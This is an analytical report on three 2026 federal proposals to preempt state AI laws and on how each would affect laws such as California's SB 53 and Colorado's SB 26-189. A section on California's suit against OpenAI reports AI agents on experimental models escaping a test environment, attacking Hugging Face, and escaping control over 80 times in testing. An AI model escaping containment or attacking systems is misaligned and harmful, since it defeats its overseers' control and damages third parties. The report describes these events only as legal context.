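# The Great American AI Act Compared with Other 2026 Federal Proposals to Override State AI Laws

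## What is federal preemption, and what are the three proposals?

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It has become one of the most contested questions in US AI regulation because several states, including California, New York, Illinois and Colorado, have enacted AI laws while Congress has mostly debated. Three federal proposals published in 2026 would replace some of those state laws with national rules. On 18 March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (the Blackburn draft). The White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (the White House Framework) on 20 March. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (the June draft).

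### How a federal law displaces a state law

The legal basis for preemption is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds judges in every state to follow it even when their state's law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes two kinds of preemption. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation contains a clause identifying the state laws it overrides. In implied preemption, a court infers the override from the federal law's structure and purpose. The court may do so because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law, because nobody could comply with both laws, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

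The 2026 proposals all use express preemption, but a statute with an express clause can also preempt state law by implication, beyond what the clause describes. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a federal car-safety statute did not cover common-law claims over automobile safety, but that the statute and its regulations still blocked those claims because the claims conflicted with federal law.

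Courts decide how far an express preemption clause reaches mainly by reading it. The Supreme Court calls the purpose of Congress the "ultimate touchstone" and looks for it first in the statute's text. Judges often used to presume that Congress had not meant to override the states, but in 2016 the Court held that this presumption no longer applies to express clauses. Courts have also given some common phrases specific meanings, such as state laws "related to" a subject and state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones. Courts bring that case law to any new bill that uses the same phrase, and a change of two or three words can determine whether a whole category of state laws is preempted.

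A savings clause lists the state laws that the preemption clause leaves in force. Some savings clauses protect whole categories of state law. Others preserve people's right to sue, or provide that complying with the federal rules does not excuse a company from liability under other law. Here too, the effect depends heavily on the exact wording (Duke University, 2022). A sunset is the date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it.

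The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 shows how all of these parts fit together. Its preemption clause barred state and local governments from taxing internet access, and from levying multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A state that wanted to start taxing internet access in 1999 therefore could not. A state that was already doing so before 1 October 1998 could continue, because the act contained a grandfather clause, a kind of savings clause that protects existing laws. The whole ban had a three-year term, so without further action by Congress, the first state could have introduced its tax in late 2001.

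The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) traces a series of extensions that ended on 24 February 2016, when Congress made the ban permanent. The same legislation set the grandfather clause, which protected existing state taxes, to expire on 30 June 2020. One statute doesn't prove a general rule, but this one shows that Congress may well change a law before its sunset date, which only determines what happens if Congress doesn't act.

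The act also shows that a preemption clause can leave courts with much to decide, even when it defines its terms. Illinois required out-of-state internet retailers to collect a tax if they paid local websites for sales that came through a link. In 2013 the state's supreme court struck the law down as discriminatory, because retailers with the same marketing deals in print or on the air did not have to collect the tax. In 2019, more than twenty years after Congress wrote the clause, an Illinois appellate court let Chicago keep its 9% amusement tax on streaming. The taxpayer had objected that the city treated jukeboxes and live shows differently, but the court upheld the tax, reasoning that streaming was not the same service.

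The Constitution also limits preemption, but the extent of that limit is unsettled. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that barred states from authorizing sports betting, holding that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. Some scholars think this reasoning could invalidate any statute that simply forbids states to pass a certain kind of law. Others think a preemption clause is constitutional if it can be read as giving private parties a federal right to be free of the state rule.

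The general arguments for and against preemption long predate AI. Supporters argue that complying with many different sets of rules is costly and that federal agencies have expertise. Critics respond that states can experiment, that they are closer to their voters, and that state courts compensate people for injuries that no federal regulator foresaw.

### The state laws at stake

The comparison below uses six state laws as test cases. They range from rules on how a company builds an AI model to rules on how another business uses one, a distinction that matters because of how the proposals are worded. As of December 2026, the three California laws are in force and the other three are due to start on 1 January 2027.

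California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The biggest of these developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who blow the whistle. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026.

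Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post high-level summaries of their models' training data. Its duties also began on 1 January 2026. The third California law, SB 942, includes requirements on watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people or software can recognize it. The compliance site AI Law Tracker gave its start date as 2 August 2026. Neither is a safety law in the sense that SB 53 is, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office that lists AB 2013 and part of SB 942 among the laws the June draft would displace.

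New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is much like SB 53, and both became law in late 2025, as the Daily Herald reported. New York's law is stricter in places. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and requires large developers to keep their ownership filings with the state current. AI Law Tracker lists its start date as 1 January 2027, but the tracker may be unreliable. In July 2026 it still listed Colorado's original AI act, which the state had repealed in May.

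Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, a month after the June draft appeared. The act borrows heavily from the California and New York laws but adds a requirement found in neither. Large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits do not take effect until 1 January 2028. Those duties would cost developers the most, so the effect of any federal override in Illinois would depend as much on its date as on its scope.

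The two law firms behind those summaries describe the three statutes differently. Levi and colleagues, writing for Skadden, called the Illinois act part of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine called the three laws substantially harmonized and said they amounted to a de facto national standard, since a developer of advanced models will operate in all three states. The second description seems more accurate for frontier safety. The reporting deadlines, fines and audits differ, but a company that met the strictest version of each rule would mostly comply with all three laws. The patchwork complaint is stronger when it includes state laws on other subjects.

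Colorado's law is one of those, and its history is the most complicated of the six. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, regulated "high-risk" AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disfavor people because of a protected characteristic. Legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026, and Lowenstein Sandler (2026) records both a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. On 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed it and replaced it with a lighter regime. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" "consequential decisions" about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that businesses using such tools must give those consumers certain disclosures and rights, and warns that a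 lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new law.

The interim draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law issued on 6 October kept the start date of 1 January 2027. Business groups objected. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the duties begin no earlier than twelve months after the final rules. The department had offered only an assurance that the attorney general would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

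### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first serious attempt at a federal override came in 2025 and went much further than anything in the June draft. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while exempting laws that made AI easier to deploy. Negotiators tried shortening the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, and President Trump signed the budget bill without it three days later.

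Blackburn co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. In the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell presented the result as both a defense of state consumer protection laws and a chance to write a federal framework. Those aims are compatible. The vote is poor evidence that 99 senators oppose preemption as such, because the version they rejected would have suspended state rules for a decade with hardly any federal rules to replace them. The 2026 proposals focused mainly on what Congress might offer in exchange for an override.

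Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, but that failed too (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026). On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order lists three objections to state AI laws: fifty regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states force "ideological bias" into models; and some state laws reach beyond the state's own borders. The only example of bias it names is the Colorado act. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new administration proposal singled out the same law, two months after its repeal.

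The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations already preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. Other sections put pressure on the states by different means:

- The Secretary of Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program.
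- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the existing federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

None of this repeals a state law. The task force has to win its cases, and the agencies can preempt state laws only as far as their statutes allow. The order treats these measures as a stopgap "until such a national standard exists". Section 8 directed two presidential advisers, one responsible for AI and cryptocurrency and the other for science and technology, to draft a recommendation for legislation in which Congress would set that standard and preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation was not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety,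 on AI computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

### Two draft bills and a list of recommendations

Blackburn published first, two days before the White House. TRUMP AMERICA AI, in the bill's title, is an acronym for a much longer name that includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the bill as a way to write the December order into law. The bill has 291 pages and 17 titles, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Much of that length comes from other bills, by senators of both parties, that Blackburn included in hers.

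The connection between Blackburn's draft and the White House is looser than the draft's name suggests. Blackburn told a Senate hearing that the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this" as a starting point for discussion. When Roll Call asked the White House about the text for *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, a spokesperson spoke of productive conversations with legislators and did not address her proposal directly. Blackburn released the text as a discussion draft, which is bill text that sponsors put out for comment before they formally introduce it, so it had no bill number or committee. Some commentary, such as Steptoe (2026), nonetheless described it as legislation "introduced" by Blackburn.

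On 20 March, the White House released the recommendation that the executive order had called for, a four-page document titled *National Policy Framework* (2026). Its seven sections run from child safety to preemption and consist of short bullet points, most beginning "Congress should". ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) calls it an "ask" of Congress that creates no legal obligations. The Framework still matters in practice because the president is likely to support a bill that follows it.

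The June draft took longer because its drafters wanted support from both parties. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back an AI bill with preemption before Trahan agreed, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026). Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined them in releasing the text, making three members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The text is 269 pages long and has four titles, covering frontier AI governance, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Like Blackburn's, it is a discussion draft without legal force. Its frontier-safety part continued separately in the FRONTIER Act, a numbered House bill introduced on 23 July.

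Two of the three documents are draft statutes, and the third is a set of recommendations to Congress. None has legal effect today, but they have to be read differently. The June draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Lawyers can argue about whether California's watermarking duty in SB 942 fits those words, since it concerns marking a model's output, much as they argued over which internet taxes were discriminatory. The White House Framework recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but it doesn't define the term. No court will apply that recommendation, because Congress would first have to turn it into a clause, which it could do in many ways. Similarly, a statute with no sunset stays in force until Congress repeals it, whereas a recommendation that mentions no sunset leaves the choice to whoever drafts the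 bill.

Readers can examine the two drafts closely, although their sponsors published them in order to revise them. Quite different statutes would satisfy the Framework, so readers can only ask which ones those are.

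## Which state laws would the Great American AI Act override?

The June draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models but leave in place most state laws on how people sell or use them. The override is in section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft's full text. Under the section's main clause, no state, city or county may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This covers both new laws and those already passed.

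The draft's bar on state AI laws would apply once the draft became law, without a decision by any federal agency, and would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. This is more direct than the override described in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), which reported that the draft "would allow the federal government to preempt" state AI laws.

### What counts as development

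The bar's scope depends mostly on its definitions. The draft defines an AI model as the set of numerical weights that a machine-learning process has calculated from training data and that turn an input into an output. It sets no minimum size, so a bank's credit-scoring formula with a few dozen learned weights is a model. A chatbot is not a model under this definition, because it is a product that combines a model with an interface, content filters and account settings.

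"Development" covers what a developer does to a model before deployment. The definition lists setting training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it (training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose), and "evaluating and deciding" whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for deployment. The last item matters most for safety legislation because it makes pre-release testing and the release decision part of development. Deployment happens when someone makes the model available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

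Section 121 treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting model. Suppose a hospital takes a model that another company has already released and fine-tunes it on patient records to predict who will need intensive care. The hospital is a developer, and its training and testing count as development until its doctors can use the new model. A state could not pass an AI-specific law requiring the hospital to check the model for racial bias before then, but it could regulate how doctors use the model once it is available to them.

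The example assumes that a company deploys a model when it lets its own staff use it, but the draft is unclear about this. For the federal safety duties, section 101 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Section 121's separate definition, used for preemption, doesn't mention a third party. An AI company that runs an unreleased model internally may therefore have deployed it for preemption but not for its federal duties. If so, states could regulate internal use. The sponsors' published explanations don't mention the difference, which may be a drafting accident.

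Section 121 leaves in force state laws "of general applicability", meaning laws that apply whether or not AI is involved, and remedies under the common law, such as a negligence claim. It also leaves in force state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, including the distribution, offering and use of products that contain a model. Finally, it preserves any power that the act gives to states, chiefly the power of state attorneys general to enforce the federal rules.

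The draft does not define "general applicability". A privacy statute is presumably general, but California's privacy regulations include specific rules on automated decision-making. One of them, section 7153, concerns businesses that process personal information to train automated decision-making technology. Commentators disagree about most of section 121, but they agree that it would probably override some of these rules. An AI-specific provision could therefore be overridden even if it is part of a general law.

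### A bar on all models, with federal duties only for the largest

The bar on state development rules protects the developer of any AI model, but the federal duties in the June draft apply only to developers that have trained a frontier model and had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million.

If a company had $40 million in revenue and its largest model took a tenth of the computing power of a frontier model, no state could make it publish a safety plan, document its training data or test its model before release. The draft would not require those things either. The revenue floor would also exclude some frontier developers that state law now covers. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the three state frontier laws use revenue only to identify large developers, and that their basic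 duties apply to frontier developers of any size. Few companies with under $50 million in revenue can afford to train a frontier model, but a start-up with rich investors and no product yet could.

The federal duties deal with catastrophic risk, so they also leave a gap in subject matter. If a state required developers to check training data for bias, section 121 would block the requirement for every developer, and no federal rule would replace it.

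Part of this is deliberate. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office objects that California's AB 2013 has no size threshold, and presents the draft as relief for the start-ups and open-source developers that have to comply alongside the frontier labs. That is a fair argument about paperwork but a weaker one about safety, since a small model that ranks job applicants or sorts patients can do harm while far below the frontier threshold. General laws on discrimination and negligence would still apply to its developer, but they mostly work after someone has been hurt.

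### The six test-case laws

According to an FAQ from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and would also preempt AB 2013 and part of SB 942. Some commentators have argued that section 121 would override only the three frontier safety laws. The table compares the FAQ's list with the wording of the section.

| State law | FAQ from Trahan's office | Likely effect of section 121's wording |
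|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Federalize" | Overrides the duties on pre-release risk assessment; may spare reports of incidents after release |
| New York RAISE Act | "Federalize" | The same, and probably spares the ownership filings |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Federalize" | The same, and leaves the annual audits with little to check |
| California AB 2013 | Preempt | Probably overrides it |
| California SB 942 | Preempt in part | Probably spares the watermarking duty |
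| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not on the list | Spares the duties of businesses that use the tools; may override some duties of those that train the models |

The title of section 121 uses the word "federalize", but this has no legal effect separate from preemption. California could not enforce either SB 53 or AB 2013. Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 would be replaced by similar federal duties in the same bill. State attorneys general could enforce those duties, but state legislatures could not make them stricter.

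The bar clearly covers the core of the three frontier laws, the safety plan, which describes how a developer assesses a model's dangers and decides whether to release it. The draft's definition of development is similar. The bar applies less clearly to other parts of these laws. SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, some of which will involve models that are already public. California could argue that such a report concerns activity after deployment, in which case a developer might have to report the same incident to both the state and federal governments. New York's ownership filings concern the company, and it is hard to see how they regulate the training or testing of a model. Illinois's auditors check compliance with the rest of the Illinois act, so they would have little to do if most of it were unenforceable.

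Preemption clauses often override a state law only "to the extent" that it does something forbidden, so a court can strike down one part and keep the rest. Section 121 doesn't use that phrase. If a statute imposes one duty before release and another after, a literal reading of the section's bar could override the whole statute because of the first duty, while a literal reading of its savings clause could preserve the whole statute because of the second. A court would probably judge each provision separately anyway, but the sponsors could settle the matter by adding "to the extent".

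AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose facts about their training data, is an easier case, and the Act would probably override it. California could argue that the law regulates only publication, since it doesn't tell developers what to train on. But *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, from the newsletter Out of Control, accepts that a duty to document training data arguably regulates model development, even though it defends section 121 as extremely narrow. xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Enactment would give the company much of what it wants, at least for three years.

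The June draft would end AB 2013's requirement for a training data summary for the largest companies as well as the smallest. The FAQ says the draft would instead concentrate transparency reporting on frontier developers, but the list of what those developers must publish about a new model does not include training data. It does include the model's release date, its languages and the results of risk assessments. The nearest substitute for the summary is section 123, a federal pilot program for a voluntary documentation template, which may include the cutoff date of the training data.

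The FAQ from Trahan's office seems to overstate the draft's effect on SB 942. It describes the law as requiring AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate, but it doesn't identify which part the draft would preempt. A company watermarks an image when a user asks for one, which happens after deployment, and the law's threshold depends on how many people use the service. Both facts place the duty among those that section 121 preserves. A law that required developers to train a watermark into the model's weights would be more likely to be preempted. Because a court would start from the statute rather than one sponsor's FAQ, the sponsors need a clearer clause if they want to replace watermarking laws with voluntary federal guidelines, as the FAQ suggests.

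The draft would not override Colorado's law as a whole. The law mainly sets duties for businesses that use automated tools, and section 121 explicitly preserves state laws on use. However, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) lists the Colorado law among the state measures that the draft "would almost certainly preempt". Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, supports much of the rest of the bill.

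Colorado also puts duties on developers, and the draft might override some of those duties for some companies. Out of Control objects that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". Colorado's developers are the companies that build decision-making tools or components for them, and most of these companies build software around a model that someone else trained. This is a good answer to the claim that the draft would override the whole Colorado law, but Out of Control goes too far in treating model development as the business of a few companies with very large budgets. The draft's definition of a model has no minimum size, so a vendor that trains a small model to rank job applicants is a model developer under section 121, and so is one that fine-tunes a larger model for the same purpose. Those vendors might escape some of Colorado's developer duties,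 while a competitor that sold the same kind of tool but used a released model unchanged would not.

### The dispute over the line between development and deployment

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the distinction between development and deployment is unworkable, because many harms that appear in use originate in training. A business that deploys another company's model usually has no access to the training data or the weights. If the model is biased or encourages children to harm themselves, ARI says, only the developer can fix the underlying problem, so a state that wants it fixed has to regulate the developer. ARI applies the same reasoning to voice and likeness laws, arguing that a model will stop imitating a performer only if its developer trains it not to or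 removes the performer's work from the training data.

ARI overstates how helpless deployers are. Out of Control lists measures a chatbot operator can take without changing the model's weights, including output filters, standing instructions to the model, age-related settings, parental controls and human review. A state can also penalize an employer for using a biased hiring tool, which gives the employer a reason to buy a better one. ARI's point about evidence is harder to answer, because the proof that a model treats groups differently, or the explanation of why, may exist only in the developer's records. Plaintiffs could still demand whatever records a developer had kept, but a state probably could not require developers to keep such records.

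Whether the bar covers a borderline law depends on the phrase "specifically regulating". According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses it, so no precedent settles its meaning. He considers it narrower than "relating to", which covers any state law with a connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal anti-spam law, which covers only laws that explicitly name the subject. He predicts that courts would look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", whose operations federal law kept states from regulating. By the same logic, Bullock argues, section 121 would probably override a chatbot law that companies could realistically obey only by training their models differently.

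His example of a law at risk is Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which he says the draft might or might not preempt. The example is a poor one because, as Out of Control notes, the Idaho law requires disclosures, protocols for suicidal users and safety measures for minors, all of which an operator can build into the product. Under the law, a model's developer is also not liable when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

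The slaughterhouse case is also an imperfect guide because the June draft expressly saves state laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of AI products, so a state that regulated sales could rely on the statute's text. The draft's findings describe the preempted laws as those "specifically targeting" model development, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* uses the same two words. "Targeting" suggests that a state law's aim matters more than its side effects. For most chatbot laws now in force, the defenders have the better argument. Bullock's concern is stronger for future laws that companies could comply with only by retraining.

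A Texas law forbids, among other things, building AI systems for the purpose of making unlawful deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Bullock expects the draft to preempt this ban. Out of Control expects the ban to survive, because it concerns systems rather than models and because Texas cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Both seem too confident. A person who fine-tunes a model for this purpose violates the ban before deployment, even if Texas can't punish them until afterwards. According to Trahan's FAQ, laws on child sexual abuse material would survive as laws of general applicability. But a ban that applies only to AI developers is not obviously general, so the sponsors would do better to exempt it by name.

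The hardest laws to classify are those that require a company to have tested a model before releasing it. A state might, for example, forbid companies to offer a chatbot to minors unless its model passed a test for encouraging self-harm before release. The draft lets states regulate the offering of a product, but it counts evaluating a model before deployment as part of development. If a lab launched a chatbot with its own new model, the draft's bar on state regulation of development would probably override the state law, because the law would set a safety threshold for deployment and the draft treats evaluating such thresholds as development.

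The answer is different for a start-up that licenses the same model a month later. The lab has already deployed the model, and the start-up is not a developer unless it fine-tunes the model. If a state law requires the start-up to test the model before launching its own product, that testing happens after the lab's deployment, so the savings clause protects the law. The law could therefore bind the start-up but not the lab, even though the lab is much better placed to fix the model.

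A careful legislature could avoid most of this by regulating the result. It could forbid companies from offering chatbots that encourage minors to harm themselves, and require them to test their chatbots regularly for as long as they offer them. Both duties apply upon or after deployment. A sensible lab would still test before launch to avoid breaking the law on the first day, but the state would not have ordered it to. Bullock might reply that courts see through clever drafting. Out of Control answers that a law confined to deployment and use follows the draft's design and does not evade it. That seems right on the present wording, unless the state set a standard that companies could meet only by retraining the model.

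### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over conduct that almost all counts as development under section 121. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models had broken out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that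 every major AI lab has identified.

The June draft is not law and does not affect the case today. If it were law, Bonta's suit would probably survive because of the state laws it relies on. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices in any industry, and the state's public nuisance law, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes as covering interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is specific to AI, so both look like laws of general applicability. Public nuisance also originated in the common law, although California has written it into its Civil Code. The claims that OpenAI misled the public are even more likely to survive, because a public statement about safety is not an act performed on a model.

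Some parts of the suit would be weaker. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute. A claim based on a violation of SB 53 would be in trouble if section 121 had made that part of SB 53 unenforceable. The remedies might also cause difficulty. Xinhua reports that California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of profits, and court orders to stop the alleged practices. An order on how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its experiments would amount to a development rule for one company. OpenAI could argue that the state was specifically regulating development, even though it was enforcing a general law. California would have a good reply, since the savings clause protects general laws without any exception for particular remedies.

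OpenAI would have a better argument outside section 121. Each of that section's savings clauses begins "Nothing in this section", so none of them limits what the rest of the act might preempt by implication. Implied preemption defeated the car-safety claims in *Geier*. Under the June draft, federally licensed private auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. OpenAI could argue that a state judge who ordered stricter precautions was interfering with that federal system. California would answer that a company can obey both, and that Congress can hardly intend to shut out state attorneys general with a bill that gives them a role in enforcement. Changing "this section" to "this Act" in the savings clauses would do much to protect such suits.

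A private suit from the same month would raise the same question. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organizations ask the San Francisco court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI models acted without human control. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, so these plaintiffs would depend more than California on a court accepting that statute as a law of general applicability.

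## Which state laws would the Blackburn draft and the White House Framework override?

The Blackburn draft would override far less state AI law than its name suggests, while the White House Framework recommends overriding more than the June draft would. The Blackburn draft has no general bar on state AI laws comparable to section 121 of the June draft, although Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office promised "one federal rulebook for AI". Which state laws it would override depends mostly on the separate bills she combined in it, some of which let states set stricter rules. The Framework recommends that Congress override state rules on how companies develop AI, and some rules on how people use it and on when developers are responsible for misuse.

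### The Blackburn draft's clauses

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence... Act*, has three sections devoted to state law. Section 441, "Relationship to State laws", is in the title on children's online safety. Section 734, "Preemption", is in the title on liability for AI products. Section 1701, also headed "Preemption", comes at the end and applies to the whole bill. The titles on companion chatbots and on digital replicas (AI-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance) also include rules on state law, but within other sections.

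Section 1701 is a savings clause, despite its heading. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), nothing in the bill would preempt a "generally applicable law", including the common law and any "scheme of sectoral governance". The last phrase presumably means rules for a particular industry, such as insurance or banking. The official summary of the March draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes the same clause and mentions no general override.

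The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court would probably not treat California's SB 53 as generally applicable, because it places new requirements specifically on AI companies. A negligence rule that covers AI companies along with everyone else would count as generally applicable. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. The 2024 act protects musicians from unauthorized commercial use of their voices and prohibits copying an artist's voice by any technological means. Its wording covers more than AI, but the institute considers it obvious that advances in AI prompted it.

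The Blackburn draft would not necessarily override SB 53 just because section 1701, the savings clause, leaves it out. Another provision would have to preempt it. Section 1701 limits the preemption rules in individual titles, so it would have a purpose even if the bill didn't preempt every AI-specific law the section leaves out, though an AI company could argue otherwise. The draft also lets states pass stricter laws on chatbots for children, which would make no sense if it had already displaced every AI-specific law.

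Barnes & Thornburg advises clients not to assume they can drop their state compliance programs, since many state laws on bias audits, transparency and algorithmic accountability may survive. The advice is sound, but the firm attributes their survival to the general savings clause, which wouldn't protect an audit law written only for AI. Such a law would survive because nothing in the draft overrides it.

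The title on children's online safety, which contains the Kids Online Safety Act, would preempt state laws that conflict with it but let states protect minors more strongly, according to Latham & Watkins. For example, it would give platforms with more than 10 million monthly users in the United States ten days to respond to reports of harm to a minor, and smaller platforms 21 days. A state law giving the large platforms five days would stand because it protects minors more strongly. A state law allowing them 30 days wouldn't conflict either, since a platform that responded within ten days would comply with both.

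The title requires platforms to give parents tools for viewing the privacy settings of a child under 17. A state law that barred platforms from showing parents a 16-year-old's settings would create a real conflict, because no platform could obey both rules. The state might argue that its law protects teenagers better, especially those with abusive parents, and a court would have to decide what counts as greater protection.

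That title mostly concerns social media, games, messaging and video streaming. The draft covers chatbots for children in Title V, the GUARD Act, and Barnes & Thornburg reports that states could go further there too. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act would therefore probably stand, though commentators dispute whether it would survive the June draft.

On digital replicas, by contrast, the draft limits what states may add. Title XII contains the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right to control imitations of their voice and likeness and would preempt state lawsuits over them. Barnes & Thornburg lists exceptions for existing state laws and for state statutes on sexually explicit or "election-related" replicas. Blackburn's home state could presumably keep its ELVIS Act, which dates from 2024. A state law passed in 2028 to let actors sue over a cloned voice in a commercial would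 be preempted. The Internet Tax Freedom Act's grandfather clause similarly favored states that had acted early.

Barnes & Thornburg also reports that certain provisions would override state law where it "conflicts with" the federal rules. The most likely conflict in the product liability title concerns contracts. The title would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a person's rights or unreasonably limit liability, but some states' contract law might uphold those terms. However, section 1701 protects common law, which includes contract law. A court could reconcile the two provisions by disregarding such terms only in suits under the federal act.

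Other titles leave state law in place or give it a larger role. Title I would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. It has no preemption clause, so a state could keep or pass its own version. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duty, except against a company that the Federal Trade Commission was already suing over the same violation.

Title III would repeal Section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Because Section 230 overrides state-law claims that are inconsistent with it, repeal would remove one of the most important federal limits on state internet law.

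### The frontier clause that disappeared

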